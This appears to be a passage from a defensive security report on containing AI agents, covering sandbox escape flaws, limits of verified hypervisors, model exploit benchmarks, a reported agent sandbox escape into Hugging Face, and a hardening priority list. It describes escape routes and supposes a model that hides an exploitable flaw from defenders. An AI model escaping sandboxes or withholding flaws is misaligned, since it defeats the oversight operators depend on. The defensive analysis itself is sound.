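Like AWS, Li and colleagues assume that the compiler and their model of the hardware are correct. Their proof excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing, and does not guarantee availability. An agent that took over the unproved part of SeKVM could not read or change a monitor's memory, but it could presumably shut the monitor down.

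### Escapes without a memory error

Some recent escapes had nothing to do with memory safety. Anthropic's dashboard includes CVE-2026-41579, a flaw in runc that let a container image cause writes to the host's files. Firecracker's jailer had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-1386, in which a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) could make it overwrite files on the host. Kata Containers runs each container inside a virtual machine. The title of GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* describes an escape from that virtual machine by argument injection, in which text from a user becomes an instruction to another program. Cloud Hypervisor had a flaw that NVD's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) classifies as outside control of a file name or path.

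All four programs are written mainly in Go or Rust, so they already had memory safety, and it did not prevent these flaws. The flaws arose where the host accepts a file, a path or a setting from the sandbox's users. An agent may have more control over these inputs than an ordinary customer would. Agents that do software work often build their own container images, and some write the configuration for the jobs they start.

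Operators can avoid much of this now by writing the configuration themselves, building images in a separate sandbox, and giving each virtual machine its own disk instead of a shared folder on the host. A proof could also rule out such flaws, but only if its specification covered files and settings. The published properties of the Nitro engine concern the isolation of virtual machines, not the tools operators run around them.

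### Questions for a supplier who says "verified"

Suppliers use the word "verified" for anything from a few Kani harnesses to a proof of isolation. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) presents the 330,000-line proof on a slide that also mentions Firecracker, under the heading "Same Rigor, Broader Impact". The slide's only claim about Firecracker is that AWS took the same "security-first approach" to it, but a hurried reader could conclude that it has a comparable proof. The published work on Firecracker consists of checks on selected components.

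An assessor should therefore begin by asking for a list of the functions that the proof covers and those it doesn't, for the exact version in use. The assessor can compare this list with the requests an agent can make. If the agent can reach an operation that the proof doesn't cover, that operation needs the same scrutiny as unverified code. The assessor can also ask which optional features the proof leaves out, and whether the operator can switch them off.

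The supplier should be able to state each proved property in plain language. "No memory errors" is much weaker than "no virtual machine can read another's data", and neither guarantees that the system will keep running. For a sandbox that holds an agent, the assessor should ask about confidentiality, integrity, termination and side channels. The supplier should also say whether the proof still holds if the attacker has root privileges in the guest, since an agent often has them.

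A proof's guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Most proofs of this kind assume the compiler and processor work correctly, and some also assume that the firmware or a device does. If the proof is about a model of the program, someone has to explain how the model was made and how it is kept consistent with the code. A proof from last year gives little assurance about this year's release unless the supplier repeats it after every change, as AWS does with Kani's checks on Firecracker.

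Assessors should also find out who outside the company has examined the proof. Wilson lists a review of the Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group, but it dates from 2023, before the Isolation Engine launched. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. An assessor with access to them could run the proof checker independently, then spend most of their time reading the specification and the assumptions.

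Finally, the supplier should confirm in writing that the verified software runs on the machines the operator rents. One of Wilson's slides describes the engine's architecture as protecting "all AWS workloads", but Saidi's announcement limits the engine to Graviton5-based machines. If the engine runs only on those machines, the proof may not apply to the computers that hold an AI lab's model weights.

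## Judging how much protection this gives against a capable model

Rust and proofs can rule out certain errors, but every system described so far still has some unsafe code, some unproved code and a large C kernel beneath it. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so how much a rewrite helps depends on how many flaws it leaves and how good the attacker is at finding them. Models became much better at finding flaws during 2026.

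### How well models find and use flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, Carlini and colleagues had the model try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These exploits worked against the engine alone, so an attacker would have needed more flaws to escape the browser's sandbox. In separate work on a web browser, the model combined four flaws and did escape the sandbox.

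Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. The researchers graded the worst result of each run from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched. That is a small share of the 7,000, but a real attacker could try the same target many times.

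Such searches are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over the network. About $10,000 of runs on the media library FFmpeg found several important flaws, including one that fuzzers and reviewers had missed for 16 years.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, but this is weak evidence of how common memory errors are, because the team mainly looked for them. It did so for four reasons. Critical software is largely written in C and C++. People have audited that software so often that finding the remaining flaws is a hard test. Tools can confirm a memory error automatically, and all 112 bugs that the team had found with Opus 4.6 and reported to Firefox were real. The researchers also had experience with this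 kind of flaw. Three of the four reasons would hold even if memory errors were a minority, so memory errors probably make up a smaller share of all flaws than of the published ones. Mythos Preview also found logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password and to gain administrator rights.

Newer models have gone further. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into exploits. In other tests the model broke out of a browser's sandbox and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model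 solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covered a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had taken five months to build, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

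*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes important limits of the test. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' results. The models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, so their success is evidence of general skill at attack and doesn't show how easily they would find a memory error in a particular parser.

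OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. An operator should assume that an agent built on a current leading model is a highly skilled attacker, though probably not one that can break every system.

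### A hypothetical example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component has 40 flaws an attacker could use, and 28 of them are memory errors. That share matches the often-quoted 70 percent, which nobody has established for AI software. If a rewrite in Rust removes all 28 and adds no new flaws, the other 12 remain.

If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the chance of missing all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. The rewrite leaves 12 flaws, which raises the chance of missing them all to 54 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of skill and for a component with a single flaw.

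| Chance of finding each flaw | Misses all 40 | Misses all 12 | Misses the only flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 54% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 7% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Almost never | 0.02% | 50% |

The rewrite makes a large difference against the attacker with a 0.05 chance but almost no difference against one with a 0.5 chance, even though it removed the same errors in both cases. Persistence has much the same effect as skill. If the weaker attacker searches the rewritten component ten times, starting fresh each time, the chance that it misses every error falls from 54 percent to 0.2 percent.

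The calculation assumes that the finds are independent, but in real searches, finding or missing one flaw changes the chance of finding another. A model that understands a file format well may find several flaws in its parser, while one that misunderstands it may find none. Suppose that half of all attackers understand the format and have a 0.1 chance of finding each flaw, while the rest find nothing. The average chance is still 0.05, but attackers now miss all 40 flaws 51 percent of the time and all 12 flaws 64 percent of the time. The component therefore looks safer than in the original calculation, but the rewrite helps much less.

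The example also treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which probably makes it understate the benefit of a rewrite. An automated search works best when a tool can confirm each result, as it can for memory errors. If a model had a 0.1 chance of finding each memory error and a 0.02 chance of finding each other flaw, the rewrite would raise its chance of missing everything from 4 percent to 78 percent. This may be the best argument for a rewrite as protection against today's models, because it removes the flaws that they can most easily check. But the advantage will shrink as models get better at finding logic flaws.

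Nobody knows how likely a model is to find a flaw in a given component, but a team can estimate this by planting flaws in a private copy and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 15 of 20, its chance of finding a flaw of that kind is around 0.75. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so some should imitate subtle past errors. Old flaws that are already public make a worse test because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the model may remember them.

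### What follows for small cores, patching and layers

Against a strong attacker, most of the benefit comes from removing the last few flaws. If each flaw gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of success, going from 40 flaws to 12 barely lowers the attacker's overall chance, while going from one to none lowers it from 50 percent to zero. Developers can realistically hope to reach zero only in small programs. This favours designs like the Nitro Isolation Engine, which enforces isolation with a small core that AWS has largely proved correct. In a program as large as Linux, the number of flaws stays high however fast people fix them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in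 a single month. A sandboxed agent could probably reach only a small part of the kernel's code, though.

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and run them earlier. Suppose the team that owns the rewritten component has a 0.5 chance of finding each of the 12 flaws and fixes those it finds. An equally skilled attacker can then use a flaw only if the team missed it, which lowers the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 0.25 for each flaw. The attacker still has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, so a single search before release is far too little. Five independent searches by the team would lower that chance to about 17 percent.

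Five searches by the same model aren't fully independent, because the model tends to miss the same flaws each time. This hardly matters if the attacker is the same model, since it would probably miss them too. In AI control, though, the agent that defenders need to contain may be the lab's newest and strongest model, while they search with an older one that they trust more. They could also search with the new model, but if it wanted to escape, it could withhold the most useful flaw it found. Planted flaws would reveal a model that is generally holding back, but not one that hides a single real flaw and reports everything else.

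A fix also protects only the machines that have installed it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, warn that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and that many systems stay unpatched for some time. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws, and it picked 40 that looked usable. More than half of its attempts to gain higher privileges with those flaws succeeded. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Taking weeks to install updates is too slow for anything an agent can reach, especially if the agent can read public code and find out which versions the lab runs.

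The same applies to flaws that a team has decided to tolerate. Sergei G reports that researchers can now often produce a working demonstration, quickly and cheaply, of a flaw once dismissed because it had no known exploit. A backlog of "theoretical" problems in a component that handles an agent's data therefore needs a new review.

Separate layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If two layers each have 12 flaws and the attacker has a 0.05 chance of finding each flaw, the attacker gets through one layer 46 percent of the time and both 21 percent of the time. A stronger attacker, with a 0.5 chance of finding each flaw, almost always gets through both, but would get through two layers with one flaw each only 25 percent of the time. Each layer therefore still needs to be small enough to have few flaws, even when there are several layers.

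The layers also have to fail independently. For example, an attacker who exploits a bug in KVM bypasses both Firecracker and its jailer. A monitor on another physical machine, connected only by a simple one-way channel for logs, gives better separation than a third layer of isolation on the same kernel.

### The case for hardening

Memory errors deserve priority partly because one in an inference worker can give an attacker control of the process that holds the model's weights. Many other flaws have a limited effect, such as exposing one file or skipping one check. Some flaws in memory-safe code are just as serious, including unsafe deserialization and vLLM's evaluation of model output as Python code. But few features create such flaws, and reviewers can search for those features by name, whereas a memory error can be in almost any line of C++ that handles an array.

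Another argument for hardening is that it makes attacks more expensive, but the hypothetical example suggests that the increase is modest. If a search has a 0.05 chance of finding any given flaw, an attacker needs an average of 1.1 searches to find one before the rewrite and 2.2 after it. The rewrite reduces the number of flaws from 40 to 12, so even for a very weak attacker the cost rises by at most a factor of 3.3. If a search costs $20,000, tripling that would not deter a government, and it would matter to an agent only if the agent's budget were small.

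Making an attack harder gives more protection when a failed attempt can expose the agent. An agent can study public source code without touching the target, but it eventually has to try its attack on the real system, where a failure may leave a trace. Rust helps because an attempted out-of-bounds write normally stops the program instead of going unnoticed. An operator who treats every such stop in an agent-facing component as a possible attack gets a useful alarm that the C++ version didn't provide. Someone has to investigate these stops, though, and most will be caused by ordinary bugs. An agent that found a flaw in a private copy might also succeed on its first try, without setting off the alarm.

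AI also helps defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect it to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and use models to fix bugs before releasing new code. They compare this with fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but is now a standard defensive tool. They add that the transition may be "tumultuous".

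Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less optimistic. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, since the exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage they wanted to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step.

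Rewriting a parser avoids much of this problem because developers can compare the old and new versions before deploying the new one. If Chismon is right, AI should help defenders most in areas like memory safety, and less in watching a running network for suspicious behaviour.

### The case that hardening changes little

Attackers often don't need a memory error. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most of these cases, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. According to the same article, the NCSC saw much the same in attacks by people using AI agents, and wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Writing a server in a memory-safe language doesn't stop an agent from using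 a password it can read in a file.

This is a good reason to deal with credentials first, but a weak reason to leave the memory errors alone. These models probably used the easiest way in, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without it. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and had no planted weakness, and the models did their own security research to get in. An operator who fixes the basics should expect a capable agent to try software flaws next.

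Configuration mistakes are harder to eliminate because people keep making them. AISI missed the router error even though outside specialists had reviewed its network. Memory safety doesn't help with these mistakes, because a memory-safe program will still enforce a wrong rule. But configuration mistakes are easier to look for than unknown memory errors. A tester can work from inside the agent's environment, try every connection and compare the results with a written list of what should work. That test takes only hours and requires no knowledge of the code.

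The hardest objection to answer is that an agent could do serious harm with the access it already has, without exploiting anything. An agent doing AI research may have permission to start training jobs, change shared code, read experimental results and write files that other systems load. Hardening doesn't reduce these permissions, so the only remedies are to grant fewer of them and to monitor how the agent uses the ones it has.

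But those remedies also depend on software that an agent might take over. Memory safety is therefore most valuable in the components that enforce other controls: the gateway that approves tool calls, the sandbox, the service that stores logs, and the software that supplies data to the monitor. Many of these are also small enough to rewrite in a memory-safe language or to prove partly correct.

### The incidents involving OpenAI's agents

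In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the sandbox used for a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. OpenAI's technical report attributes this to a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

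The incident supports part of each case. The agents left through a software flaw, so basic precautions with passwords and permissions would not have been enough. A safer language might have helped, depending on the type of flaw, but "previously unknown" could describe either a memory error or a logic flaw. The agents also reached credentials, which work just as well against a service written in Rust.

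It also exposes a weakness in any inventory that starts from the inference engine. A package store doesn't run the model or hold its weights, so a team ranking components by the amount of C++ in the serving path would hardly have looked at it. But agents that write software need packages, and operators often make an exception in the sandbox so they can get them. Every such exception belongs on the list of exposed components, along with the sandbox itself.

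### Security levels for AI labs

The most widely used scale for a lab's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The result is five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with recommended measures.

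*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the levels. A lab at SL1 can stop amateurs, SL3 addresses more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 is for a lab that is a priority target of a state. The talk also says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops and other hardware. Even a perfect inference engine in the data centre wouldn't protect the weights on a stolen laptop.

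The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known. A copy updated in June 2026 lists 43 controls in 10 families and sets a target of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because labs have to plan those years ahead. Software is a lower priority in that version because it can change faster, not because it is unimportant.

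The wider effort also covers more than software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* calls for cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, partly because AI will strengthen attackers who have few resources. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research methods and design knowledge, and lists 44 ways they could leak. Someone can pass on such an insight in a short conversation, so limiting how much data leaves the building protects insights much less than it protects weights.

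These levels are useful for AI control, but they don't fit it exactly. An agent starts inside the lab, like an insider, but may have the technical skill of a strong outside team, and many copies of it can run at once. A lab could keep its weights from being stolen and still lose control of its monitor, which would be a serious failure of AI control. An assessor should therefore treat a lab's security level as evidence of how well the lab resists theft, and ask separately what the agent could change.

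### An order of priorities

The order below puts quick measures that cover many kinds of flaw before slower ones that cover only memory errors, but it would change for some operators. A team whose agents have no credentials and almost no network access can go straight to the parsers, and a cloud provider that rents machines to strangers has more reason to start with the hypervisor.

The evidence should come from the running system, since a policy document shows only what somebody intended. It should also state the test date and which model was used. A test of Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed to break in, while the next model broke in on every completed run. A result that depends on a model failing to find a flaw can't be relied on once a stronger model exists, but a proof holds as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same.

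| Priority | What to do | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove credentials, permissions and network routes that agents don't need | A tester working from inside the sandbox reaches only the services on a written list, and finds no working credentials |
| 2 | Switch off or delete features and components that agents don't need, such as nested virtualization, pickle loading and llama.cpp's RPC server | The settings and loaded libraries of a running server, and failed attempts to use each feature |
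| 3 | Install security fixes within days, or hours for software that agents can reach | For recent fixes, the dates of release and installation, including copies inside other packages |
| 4 | Keep the monitor, its logs and the power to stop an agent on separate machines | Testers who start with full control of the agent's machine can't alter past logs or block a stop command |
| 5 | Check the relationships between fields in files and requests before native code uses them | The line of code that compares each pair, and test files with inconsistent fields that the loader rejects |
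| 6 | Rewrite the parsers, decoders and gateways that handle agents' data in a memory-safe language | The old library is gone from the running process, the unsafe blocks have named reviewers, and the old and new versions agree under fuzzing |
| 7 | Search the exposed components repeatedly with the strongest models available | Dated results for each model, including the share of planted flaws it found, and a fix for every confirmed flaw |
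| 8 | Use a small, proved core for isolation where a supplier offers one | An independent run of the proof checker on the deployed version, with lists of the operations it covers and its assumptions |
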